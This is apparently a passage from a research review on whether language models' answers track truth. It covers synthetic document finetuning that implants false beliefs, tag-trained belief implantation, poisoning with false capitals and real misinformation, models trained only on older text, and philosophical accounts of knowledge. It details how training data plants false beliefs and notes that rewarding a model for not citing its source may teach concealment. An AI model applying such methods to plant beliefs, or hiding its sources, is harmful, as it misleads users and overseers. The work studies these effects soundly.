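SDF needs a new round of training for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about many claims. Each document followed a tag that contained its claim, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag. They then put an unfamiliar claim in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and their main training set had nearly half a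 million documents about 1,025 claims.

Before fine-tuning, a model will often go along with a claim in its prompt, but it usually mentions where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as showing belief only if the model relied on the claim and never cited the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. In a separate series of training runs, the rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and results were lower on claims from other sources.

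On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the method came close to ordinary SDF for three of the four classes. It did worse on the fourth, events after the cutoff, which the model tended to attribute to the prompt. The method was also weaker than SDF under push-back, when the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt raised its score under push-back, but it still fell short of SDF. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that such a reward could also teach a model not to mention its source without changing what it believes.

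They looked for hidden disbelief by decoding the model's middle layers into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often when the claim in the tag was false, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model was not just pretending to believe the false claims, although a model that had learned to accept whatever appears in the tag might produce the same result.

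This result also matters for judging SDF. A model can pass several of the tests for belief on a claim it has just read, without training on documents about that claim, because it has learned a general habit of treating tagged claims as its own knowledge. Resistance to challenge distinguishes the two methods better.

We also learn little about sensitivity from this habit. If the model will assert whatever someone puts in the tag, its answer depends on that person, and its weights still contain everything it learned about the actual fact in pretraining.

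### Revision or upbringing

The main objection to treating SDF as a test of sensitivity, as with short retraining runs, is that the model learned from ordinary text first. Llama had learned that cakes bake at 350°F, and developers had turned it into a chat assistant, before anyone trained it on a document that recommended 450°F. SDF therefore measures how a model revises what it has learned, rather than what it would have learned if cooks had always written 450°F.

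The difference can distort the result in either direction. Evidence from earlier training may keep the model from adopting a claim that it might have believed if it had been trained on the fictional world's text from the start. But half of the documents in the last stage of training concern that one claim, and none of them disputes it. In a world where cakes baked best at 450°F, the temperature would appear in scattered recipes among millions of pages on other subjects. A model trained on that world's text might hold the belief less firmly than an SDF model does, or at least mention it less often.

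Training on such a narrow subject also leaves traces that ordinary learning presumably doesn't. One implanted claim was about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. An SDF model trained without the marker and the web pages might bring up Relyvrio when someone asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. In a smaller model, the traces appeared even in activations on unrelated web pages. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations before and after SDF and could identify the implanted topic from the result. When they added more of this difference to the model's activations, it produced text resembling the synthetic documents.

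Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was often enough to get it to mention the implanted claim. This needn't mean that the model doubted the claim. Models brought up the topic readily, and they mentioned the claim about as often when asked what *true* information they had recently been trained on as when asked for false information.

Slocum and colleagues reply in part that the marker and the web pages removed most of these traces without much loss of belief, so a model's tendency to mention a claim isn't the same as its belief in it. The final models still brought up the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

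Sutradhar and Roger found a different side effect when they asked models whether various places and things were real, using 24 real names and 24 fictional ones, some invented for the test. Models trained by SDF on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell the real names from the fictional ones, while the model that took its claims from a tag kept most of it. If SDF makes a model more likely to accept invented names in general, that may explain some of its apparent belief in a particular invented institute or researcher.

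For these reasons, SDF can't be used to estimate the probability in the earlier formula, the chance that a model says p after training on the text of a world where p is false. It does show that training on text alone can lead a model to stop asserting one claim, assert another, and reason from the new one under different wordings and some pressure. Weight editing left this in doubt, and it is most of what belief requires in the sense used here.

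### Events after the cutoff

A defender of SDF can point to claims about events after the knowledge cutoff. The model has read nothing about how those events turned out, so SDF looks more like teaching it something new than revising what it already learned. Implanted beliefs about these events were also the hardest to tell from real knowledge.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the choice of claims weakens it. Slocum and colleagues chose true events that were newsworthy and often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. In the false versions, these events hadn't happened, as a model with an earlier cutoff would expect anyway. The original model therefore already tended toward the false versions, which left SDF little to change. On direct questions, the original model declined to answer about half the time because the event was too recent for it, while the SDF model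 declined 20% of the time. The scores count only actual answers, so they don't show how much training increased the model's willingness to answer.

The probe results for this class are also less impressive than they seem, because the model had no information contradicting the implanted falsehoods that the probes missed. Similarly, a person who has read one false news report on a subject, and nothing else, knows nothing that contradicts it.

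A cleaner experiment would use two copies of the same model. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025. One copy could train on documents reporting that, and the other on equally many documents, in the same styles, reporting that Indonesia had withdrawn. If each copy gave the answer in its own documents and drew the matching conclusions about trade and diplomacy, the experiment would have measured sensitivity to the text without any unlearning. The copy trained on the true reports would serve as the second group of models that the adherence condition requires. Mixing the reports thinly into a large body of ordinary text would address much of the objection about density.

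### Why gravity is harder than cake

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, it would cut the force to an eighth. Models trained on documents about the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but they could identify the law as false when the researchers asked them to criticize a text that stated it. When shown full descriptions of both worlds and asked to choose between them, models seldom chose the false one if its claim was egregiously false. In the cake example, Qwen compared the two temperatures and chose the wrong one.

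One explanation is that the model has some grasp of how the world works, and the inverse-cube law doesn't fit. If circular orbits followed that law and Earth's year stayed the same, the length of a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun, instead of the distance to the power of 1.5. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far away as Earth, so its year would last about 90 of ours, not 29. Every page that gives the length of Saturn's year is therefore evidence against the law, even if it never mentions gravity. Advice on cakes is connected to fewer other facts.

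The other explanation is that the correct formula appears so often in textbooks that 40,000 documents can't displace it. If so, a false formula repeated as often would be just as hard to displace.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. The best predictor of whether SDF would work was the probability the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. That probability would be low whether the true answer was merely familiar or was supported by many other facts. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility, which might come closer to testing its understanding, predicted success less well.

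Two further results suggest that models don't check their beliefs against each other very thoroughly. When the researchers confronted SDF models with known facts that conflicted with a claim, the models usually kept the claim and added a vague remark about the need for nuance. The models also rarely changed position while reasoning. When they did, they usually moved toward the truth if the claim was egregious, but toward the falsehood if it was plausible. A model that tested each claim against the rest of its knowledge should have moved toward the truth in both cases, though less often for plausible claims.

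A model also wouldn't be at fault for rejecting the inverse-cube law, since the astronomy it learned earlier still supports the inverse-square law. It is also unclear what text a model that tracks the truth should have followed if gravity obeyed an inverse-cube law, because planets wouldn't keep stable orbits and there would be no physics textbooks. The cake documents at least resemble text that somebody might have written, since if cakes had always baked best at 450°F, cooks would have noticed and cookbooks would have said so.

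To separate understanding from repetition, an experimenter would need to compare claims that appear equally often in the training text but differ in how much else depends on them. For example, they could compare the inverse-square law with an equally familiar but arbitrary rule, such as the number of players on a soccer team. If SDF could easily change the rule but not the law, repetition alone wouldn't explain the difference.

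## False documents, and models trained on text from earlier times

Nothing in the documents about 450°F ovens warned readers that they were false. Falsehoods in ordinary text often come with a warning, as when a fact-checker quotes a rumor to reject it or a claim appears only on a site with a poor reputation. A model that took account of such warnings could train on a great deal of false text and still end up with true beliefs. Researchers have tested this by planting false text about facts that have not changed, so a model that follows the text ends up wrong. Others have trained models only on text from before a certain date, when the world was different. A model that follows this older text learns the facts of an earlier time, along with that time's mistakes.

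### Warnings and famous names

In further experiments with SDF, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every false document. One version stated that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the fictional world and identified which parts were untrue. Another introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

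The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models readily picked out the disclaimer and recognized that the content was false. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF made no difference.

This matters for sensitivity because a disclaimer is part of a text's evidence about p. If p is false and writers know it, many of them will mention p only to deny it. A model that learns p from these denials will believe p even though it is false. In this case the writers have correctly denied p, so the failure lies in how the model gets from the text to its answer. Training on next-token prediction may encourage this failure, since a model has to predict "450°F" in the body of the document whether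 or not the first line calls it false. Still, these documents are a harsher test than most real corrections, because about 500 tokens after the warning treated the claim as true, whereas a fact-checking article usually gives the correct account at length.

Labeling did work when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats instead of documents and began each chat with an instruction to pretend that a false set of facts was true. When they tested the model without that instruction, it no longer treated the claims as true. The same instruction at the top of documents completely blocked only the egregious claims. They suggest that the chats trained a role the model could play and didn't change how it ordinarily answers. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report a direct test of it.

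They also varied how credible the documents looked. It made no clear difference whether they replaced every person and institution with a famous real one, replaced them with believable invented ones, or removed all affiliations. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, most of all when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Those descriptions are technical, so the model may simply have been less familiar with their wording.

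### A source with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a mark of reliability can change what a model learns. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

1. The model trains on short "definitions", each made of a tag, an alias and a famous person's name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate examples ask about the alias, for instance what xyz did, and give an answer ("Queen"). With one tag, the answers always fit the person named in the definition. With another tag, they never do.
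2. The model trains on new definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions or answers.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The tags were random strings of letters, so the first stage was the only place the model could have learned which one to rely on.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that carried the reliable tag. It predicted the definitions equally well under both tags, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size. It also depended on word order, and disappeared when the person's name came before the alias.

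In a variation, the reliable tag was sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. When the tags still predicted truth well overall, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. It had learned to rely on a source's overall reliability, sometimes against the evidence about a particular definition.

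However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never encountered than on those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to treat two familiar sources differently, but it doesn't clearly show that a model trusts a source with a good record more than an unfamiliar one.

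The most likely reason disclaimers and famous names mattered so little in SDF is that nothing in the training rewarded the model for heeding them. In the first stage of the tag experiment, the model predicted the answers better if it relied on the right definitions and worse if it relied on the wrong ones. In SDF, the other documents about cakes all gave 450°F, and the web pages mixed in with them were about other things, so ignoring the disclaimers didn't make the model's predictions worse. The model had presumably learned in pretraining what "this is false" means, since it could explain the warnings when asked, but being able to explain a warning doesn't ensure that training on the text below it has less effect.

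The amount of text may matter too. If 40,000 documents support a claim and none contradict it, the model might give each document somewhat less weight and still learn the claim. A fairer test of credibility would use far fewer documents, or set respectable sources for one claim against dubious sources for a rival claim. Li and colleagues set newspapers against novels in this way and did find a preference.

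Sutradhar and Roger's model had learned to accept claims in a tag. After further training with rewards, it also accepted claims written as news articles and policy documents. In both this experiment and the one with random tags, "reliable" meant only that a source agreed with other text in the training set.

### A false answer that seldom reaches a decision

Tian and Rizoiu planted falsehoods in training data without any disclaimer and tested how far they spread. They continued training eight models on a corpus that included, for each of several countries, 1,000 short statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matched control models on the same corpus with the true capitals instead.

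They then used each model in a guessing game. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the planted one. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program has no other information, so its choice changes only if the model's answers change. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the eight models. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

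| Model | Planted capital preferred when asked directly | Planted card chosen, true training | Planted card chosen, false training | Correct card chosen, true training | Correct card chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

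Across all eight, the models preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but training on the false documents made them choose the planted card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

The game's scoring explains only part of this gap. Most of it already appears between completing a sentence and answering a yes-or-no question. For the smallest Qwen model, the answer to a single question that separates the true capital from the planted one favored the planted capital on 42.4% of boards after false training, compared with about 28% for models trained on the truth. Only four of the game's seven questions separate the two capitals, and the planted card usually needs at least three of those four answers to win. If the four answers were independent, the planted capital would get three or more of them about 21% of the time after false training and 7% after training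 on the truth. These rates are close to the game's results, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards.

The direct questions were also easy to answer with the planted capital, because the model only had to complete short statements much like the planted ones, and the scoring compared only the true and planted capitals. Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest case, because it plays the game almost perfectly after truthful training. After false training it completed the sentence with the wrong capital, but its yes-or-no answers still led to the right card on 96.1% of boards. In the sense of belief used here, its belief in the true capital had hardly weakened. An experimenter who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the model almost always followed the altered text.

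This doesn't contradict the finding that SDF affects related tasks, since Tian and Rizoiu planted bare statements, not varied documents.

False training could also weaken a model's preference for the truth without changing its answer. In a run with half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct choice to the planted one. The average log-probability gap per token in favor of the true capital in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15.

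In one study, models were trained on text that replaced true capitals with false ones, then given corrective training on the true capitals. They then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but chose the right card on only 10.8% of boards, worse than guessing. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods chose correctly on 88.4% of boards after the same correction. The models trained on the falsehoods chose the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so retaining it doesn't explain their errors. They answered "true" about half the time whatever the question, which suggests that they had lost the ability to answer such questions. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

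Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183.

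To separate the effect of the number from that of the story, the researchers wrote passages that varied each independently. Models trained on passages describing arrests for arson asserted such arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. When the passages described charges instead, the models never asserted arrests for arson, even with the number 183. The models had therefore learned the event the text described, independently of the number. This is more than a surface regularity, though what they learned was false. The study covers one rumor and one model, with three training runs per condition.

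### A disease that does not exist

Researchers made up a disease called bixonimania, and chatbots have since described it to users as though it were real. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they may have found the disease there during the conversation rather than learned about it in training. The case is therefore not clear evidence that false text entered a model's memory outside the laboratory. Tian and Rizoiu make the same distinction about a 2020 incident in which Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers because it selected misleading web pages as sources.

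When a question names bixonimania, a model may describe the disease only because the user seems to assume it exists, even if the model has never encountered it. To show that a model had learned of the disease in training, a researcher would have to turn off web search, ask about the symptoms without naming the disease, and compare the answers with those of a model whose training ended before the hoax. Without such a comparison, the case shows that chatbots can repeat a fiction, but not whether any model believed it without web search.

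### Training that stops in 1913

Unlike planted falsehoods, old text is connected to the facts, because its writers were describing the world around them. Researchers also don't have to guess what those writers would have written. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries.

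Fine-tuning could have introduced modern material, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models to teach a model to answer questions. The researchers therefore built each example answer from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

They tested the model on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The first test measured how improbable the model found a description of each event together with its year:

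bits per byte = −ln P(description and year) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The average was 1.24 for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. The average for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the centuries. TypewriterLM's rise would be expected if it has no information about later events, but descriptions of the later twentieth century also contain words that a reader in 1913 would never have seen.

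In the second test, models had to explain an event and give its year. The test used 1,744 questions that a modern model could answer. Strict scoring required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while lenient scoring required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of questions that TypewriterLM and three similar models answered correctly.

| Model | Text ends | Events before cutoff, strict | Before, lenient | Events after cutoff, strict | After, lenient |
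|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Events after the cutoff had not happened when the training text was written, so a model that follows the facts of its time should show no knowledge of them. All four models do well by this measure. TimeCapsuleLLM scores perfectly, but it also recalls almost nothing from before its cutoff, so it resembles the model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

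Poor recall also makes it hard to tell how much later material has leaked into a corpus. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events would have leaked in. The true figure could be higher, because a model is less likely to learn about an event from a passing mention than from many histories, or lower, if some of the answers were lucky guesses.

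Some of the leaks occurred because libraries often date a periodical by the year it began, which let later volumes through the filter. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a congressional journal that started in 1789. Luo and colleagues also report that Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936.

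### Chinese court records

Collections of old Chinese books often lack dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes training a model on Classical Chinese text from before 1840. The first attempt to date the books relied on the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

Liu exposed the problem by giving the model a list of emperors' official reign names ending with Daoguang (1821 to 1850). The most probable next character was the first one in "Xianfeng", the reign that followed. Liu then re-dated the books with the help of a modern language model, removed later passages and trained a new model with 983 million weights. In the new model's predictions, that character ranked 203rd. The corpus still contained some later material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

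Liu looked for a cutoff in the model itself using a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. For each period, Liu divided the model's bits per character by those of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. It barely changed for other modern models. But it also rose for models trained on older Chinese text without an 1840 cutoff, so a rise alone isn't enough to tell when a model's training text ends.

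Liu therefore trained two smaller models in the same way, one on the corpus up to 1840 and the other on the same corpus plus later court records and some other later books, which added 2.7% to its length. The two models performed almost identically on events of every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them did worse, by 7% at first and by 10% to 20% from the 1840s on. Most of the work on dated models lacks a paired comparison like this.

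However, it measures how well a model predicts the wording of a history that drew on those same records. Of the six-character sequences in the history's entries up to 1820, 17% also occur in the training text, compared with 2% to 4% for entries after the 1840s. A model could predict the entries better by knowing stock phrases and officials' names, without holding any belief about what happened.

The comparison also shows a delay between events and their appearance in text. The model's knowledge runs out nearer 1820 than 1840, because officials did not compile the court chronicle of the Daoguang reign until 1856. Much of what happened in China in the 1820s and 1830s was not yet in the books by 1840.

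### Facts that changed and errors of the time

Text up to 1900 and text up to 1930 differ on who is president of the United States because the presidency changed hands. If a model trained on the earlier text answered "McKinley" and one trained on the later text answered "Hoover", each answer would have been true when that model's training text ended. In both cases, newspapers would have reported the fact correctly and the model would have learned it from them.

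No such difference would appear for the claim that the continents have never moved. Most geologists believed it in 1913, but it was false then too. Text from 1913 is therefore a sample of what people write when the claim is false, and most of it asserts the claim. A model that learned faithfully from that text would repeat the error. In the earlier formula, nearly all the failure would come from the first factor, P(c | p false).

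The event tests show only that models mostly lack knowledge of what happened after their cutoff. This means a model dropped a belief or never formed it, rather than replacing one answer with another. Neither study systematically asked models with different cutoffs a question whose answer had changed between those cutoffs. Liu's list of reign names comes closest, but the repaired model did not stop at the current reign and went on to repeat names from earlier ones.

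A model trained on text up to a certain date might well name the wrong president for that date, too, because its corpus contains far more text about past presidents than about the latest one. The earlier example of the tower that moved last month raised the same problem, since most text about the tower would predate the move. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM for the meaning of "matches", it described matching or adjusting things and left out the kind that light fires, although those had been in use for most of the nineteenth century.

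A model trained on text from earlier times will probably repeat theories that have since been discarded, but neither study tested this. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the easier questions correctly on a modern school science test. That score doesn't separate questions whose accepted answer has changed since 1913 from the rest.

A dated model that rejected an error of its time would be more interesting than one that repeated it. Suppose a model trained on text from 1913 concluded that the continents had moved, because the fossils and coastlines described in its corpus fit together better that way. It would have used evidence in its sources to reach a fact that contradicted what most of them asserted. Luo and colleagues mention a related proposal, the "Einstein test", which would check whether a model that knows only the physics of an earlier time could make a later discovery by itself. Passing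 would mean little unless the researchers could rule out leakage, since one misdated journal volume might contain the answer.

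## What the tests show about knowledge

Suppose an experimenter trains two models in the same way, one on ordinary text and the other on text from a world in which the Eiffel Tower has always stood in Rome. Asked where the tower is, the first model outputs "Paris" and the second outputs "Rome", and each model's answers to related questions are consistent with that location. None of the experiments described so far fully carries out this test, and even a perfect result would show only that the answer changes with the text. To conclude that the first model knows where the tower is, we would also have to show that following text can be enough for knowledge. If a model failed the test, we would have to ask whether knowledge requires sensitivity at all.

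### Learning a capital from an atlas

A schoolgirl reads in an atlas that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If the atlas had listed Sydney, she would believe that instead. Most people would still say that she knows the capital. Atlas makers are careful about such facts, and if the capital were Sydney, the atlas would have listed Sydney.

A model that learns the capital from text seems to be in the same position as the schoolgirl. Her belief also depends on the two links in the earlier formula, from the fact to the text and from the text to the answer. If both links are strong, her belief is sensitive, and it seems unfair to demand more of the model. The model may be unable to name its source, but most adults know the capital of Australia without remembering where they learned it.

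Some philosophers would count the source's methods as part of the hearer's. Becker and Black report Sandy Goldberg's argument that the best, though imperfect, description of a hearer's method mentions the speaker and how she formed her belief. The schoolgirl's method is then "relying on mapmakers who consulted official records", not just "reading". A model's method would include relying on the guidebook writers who had seen the tower. It would also include relying on the dictator's propaganda office, which explains why a model can learn faithfully from that office without gaining knowledge.

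The comparison is looser for a model because its answers rarely depend on one speaker. A thousand documents may contribute to the answer "Paris", some written by people who had climbed the tower and others by people who had copied a brochure. Goldberg's description doesn't settle which of these writers count as part of the method, just as Barrington found no principled way to describe the grandmother's method.

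### Checking and correction

The schoolgirl can also do things that a closed-book model can't. She chose an atlas over a novel. If an Australian classmate told her the atlas was wrong, she could consult another, and if she visited Canberra, she would find the parliament there. Someone might therefore argue that text gives knowledge only to readers who can check it and correct their beliefs by observing the world.

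Reynolds sets out what these abilities add. A system has "corrective control" over some kind of claim if it can detect and repair new errors, which takes five features:

1. Target access: relevant changes in the world reach the system.
2. Detectability: the system can register a mismatch by consulting some standard.
3. Independence: the check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
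5. Effective uptake: the system can improve its output in time.

Reynolds imagines a thermometer linked to a separately calibrated monitor, which correctly signals that the thermometer has drifted. If everybody ignores the monitor, the readings stay wrong, even though the only thing missing is an effective response to the signal.

Asking a closed-book model the same question twenty times and taking the most common answer adds little, because if the weights encode the wrong capital, most of the answers will probably share the mistake. Objecting may work better, since the model may accept the correction for the rest of the conversation, but the weights don't change, so the next user gets the old answer. A web search gives access to current records, but not to anything that nobody has recorded. For these reasons, Reynolds attributes corrective control to the model, tools and people together,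 not to the model alone.

Corrective control and what Reynolds calls "truth-tracking" both differ from Nozick's sensitivity condition. A model's closed-book answer about the Eiffel Tower may be sensitive even though nothing can correct the model now.

People can also be cut off from correction. If the schoolgirl grew up and was shipwrecked alone on an island, she couldn't consult an atlas or meet an Australian, but she would still know that Canberra is the capital. Knowing a settled fact therefore doesn't seem to require that anything could correct her now. Being open to correction matters more for facts that change, such as who is prime minister, and both she and the model will go out of date on those.

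The objection is more persuasive when it concerns how she formed the belief. She had some reason to trust the atlas and would have hesitated if it had been labeled as fiction. But the models in the SDF experiments learned plausible claims even from documents explicitly labeled as fabricated.

Barrington describes a patient who makes a similar mistake. A doctor offers him two tests for a disease and explains that a mass of evidence has discredited one of them. He chooses the discredited test anyway, it comes back positive, and he believes the result. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is very accurate. If he hadn't had the disease, the test would have come back negative and he wouldn't have believed that he had it. His belief meets Nozick's conditions, but Barrington denies that he knows he has the disease, because he was very lucky that the test worked.

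A model would resemble this patient if it learned a true claim from documents that someone had wrongly labeled as fake. Its answer might track the truth only because the model had ignored a good reason for doubt. The case suggests that following accurate text isn't always enough for knowledge, but it doesn't show that models lack knowledge of the French capital, since ordinary text about Paris carries no such label.

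Reynolds proposes experiments on live correction but reports no results from real systems. In one, a model would answer medical questions, some about published guidelines and others about a particular patient's current state. Access to records should help mainly with questions about the guidelines, while a measuring tool should help mainly with questions about the patient. Another experiment would update a record in some trials and compare a system that has a frozen copy with one that can consult the live version. Retraining experiments can't make that comparison, because they test only what a model inherits from its training text.

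### A bag of rubbish and an albino raven

A model might fail a test of sensitivity and still know the answer. Melchior discusses two similar cases involving people. In Sosa's case, a man who has dropped his rubbish down the chute seems to know that the bag is in the basement, although he would think so even if it had snagged. In Jonathan Vogel's case, sixty golfers are about to play a difficult hole, and a man believes that they won't all get a hole-in-one. He surely knows this, although his belief is insensitive, since he would hold it beforehand even if all sixty were going to succeed.

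Kelly Becker accepts that such beliefs are insensitive and denies that they are knowledge. He thinks Jonathan knows only that sixty holes-in-one are very improbable. Wallbridge, another defender, argues that the belief about the rubbish is sensitive if we let the past vary. If the bag weren't in the basement, the reason would presumably be that the man had never dropped it, rather than a freak snag, so he wouldn't believe it was there.

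Melchior replies that neither defense works, because some inductive beliefs are sensitive and others aren't. Carl sees many black ravens and concludes that the next one is black. If it weren't, it would be an albino and the others would still be black, so his belief is insensitive whether or not we let the past vary. Rachel hears that many of her classmates got a B and concludes that she did too. Unknown to her, the examiner rolled a die to choose one grade for everybody. If Rachel hadn't got a B, neither would they, so her belief is sensitive. Yet Carl and Rachel seem to have equally good evidence, so it's odd to say that she knows and he doesn't.

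A model would still say that the bakery in the earlier example was open if it had shut just after training ended. Similarly, a traveler who had missed a day's news would still believe that the Eiffel Tower was standing if it had fallen that day, yet we would hardly deny that she knows it is standing. Insensitivity on questions like these is therefore a poor reason to deny that a model knows the answer.

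Not every insensitive answer is comparable to the man's belief about the bag, however. The model that said Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa may have guessed from his name. A bag in a chute almost always reaches the basement, but a person with an Ethiopian name can easily die elsewhere. A model that still says "Paris" after an experimenter has thoroughly rewritten its corpus has kept its answer despite a change in its evidence, whereas the man's evidence would have been the same if the bag had snagged. The cases would be comparable if he went on believing that the bag was in the basement after a neighbor told him it was stuck.

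### Red barns and invented towns

If someone knows one thing and knows that it implies another, it seems she can come to know the second by inference. Philosophers call this principle closure. Becker and Black suggest that the best-known and most damaging criticism of sensitivity is that it appears to violate closure.

Topey retells Saul Kripke's version of the imitation barn story, set in a district where real barns are always red and imitations are always green. A visitor sees a real barn. If it hadn't been there, somebody would have put up a green imitation in its place. The visitor would still have believed he was looking at a barn, which makes that belief insensitive. But he wouldn't have believed he was looking at a *red* barn, which makes that belief sensitive. On a simple sensitivity account, he would therefore know that there is a red barn in front of him without knowing that there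 is a barn.

According to Becker and Black, Nozick was aware of such consequences and restricted closure. On his view, an inference gives knowledge only when the belief in the premise also tracks the truth of the conclusion. Adams and Clarke argue that the visitor knows both things, because his method relied on the barn's reddish look and he wouldn't have used it on a green imitation. Becker objects that, intuitively, the visitor knows neither.

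Topey builds on a suggestion by Becker and others and divides the claim that there is a red barn into ingredients. The front must be red, and there must be a real barn behind it. The visitor would have noticed a different color, but not a missing interior. Topey requires a belief to be sensitive to every ingredient, and offers this as a test of whether the belief is true by luck, not as an analysis of knowledge.

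The same problem could arise for a model. Suppose a gazetteer lists a real town called Eastmere with 4,000 inhabitants. Hoaxers have added many invented towns to the gazetteer, always without a population, and one of them would have added Eastmere if it hadn't existed. A model trained on the gazetteer would then still have said that Eastmere is a town, but not that it has 4,000 inhabitants. An experimenter might change the figure to 6,000 and find that the model's answer changes to match. This would show that the model's belief about the population depends on the text, but not whether it would still believe in the town if the town didn't exist. To find that out, she would have to vary the town's existence and its population separately.

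Closure also raises a problem about skeptical possibilities. If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then it isn't in Rome with every guidebook mistaken. A model's belief in that consequence is insensitive, because if the tower were in Rome and every guidebook were mistaken, the model would have learned the mistake. Roush and Topey both allow such a belief to get its standing from the belief that implies it, as long as the believer respects the connection between them. People usually do, but a model may not, since editing experiments often changed one answer and left others inconsistent with it. An experimenter would therefore have to test whether the model respects the connection.

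Some critics of sensitivity prefer a condition called safety, which Becker and Black state roughly as requiring that p be true in every close world where the person believes it.

### Whether there is a belief to test

All of this assumes that the model believes something, which Hase and colleagues give several reasons to doubt. One is that a model trained on the work of many authors may simulate speakers instead of having views of its own. It might continue a tour guide's speech as a guide would, and a conspiracy theorist's as a conspiracy theorist would. If so, only the simulated speakers have beliefs, and an altered corpus might change what one kind of speaker says but not what another says.

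A model may also be more like a database, which does not aim to keep its entries true or consistent. The people who built it are then responsible for any contradictions. A database can still respond to facts, as a railway's departure list changes when a train is late, but nobody would say the list believes anything. Hase and colleagues point out that fine-tuning pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, which makes both comparisons less apt. They add that nobody knows how large this effect is.

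A model can express confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 0.8, or it can write "I am 80% sure" and give those words a probability near 1. The two can disagree, and Hase and colleagues see no clear way to tell which one reflects the model's own confidence. Many of the experiments described earlier compared probabilities, so they may have detected changes that would never appear in what the model writes.

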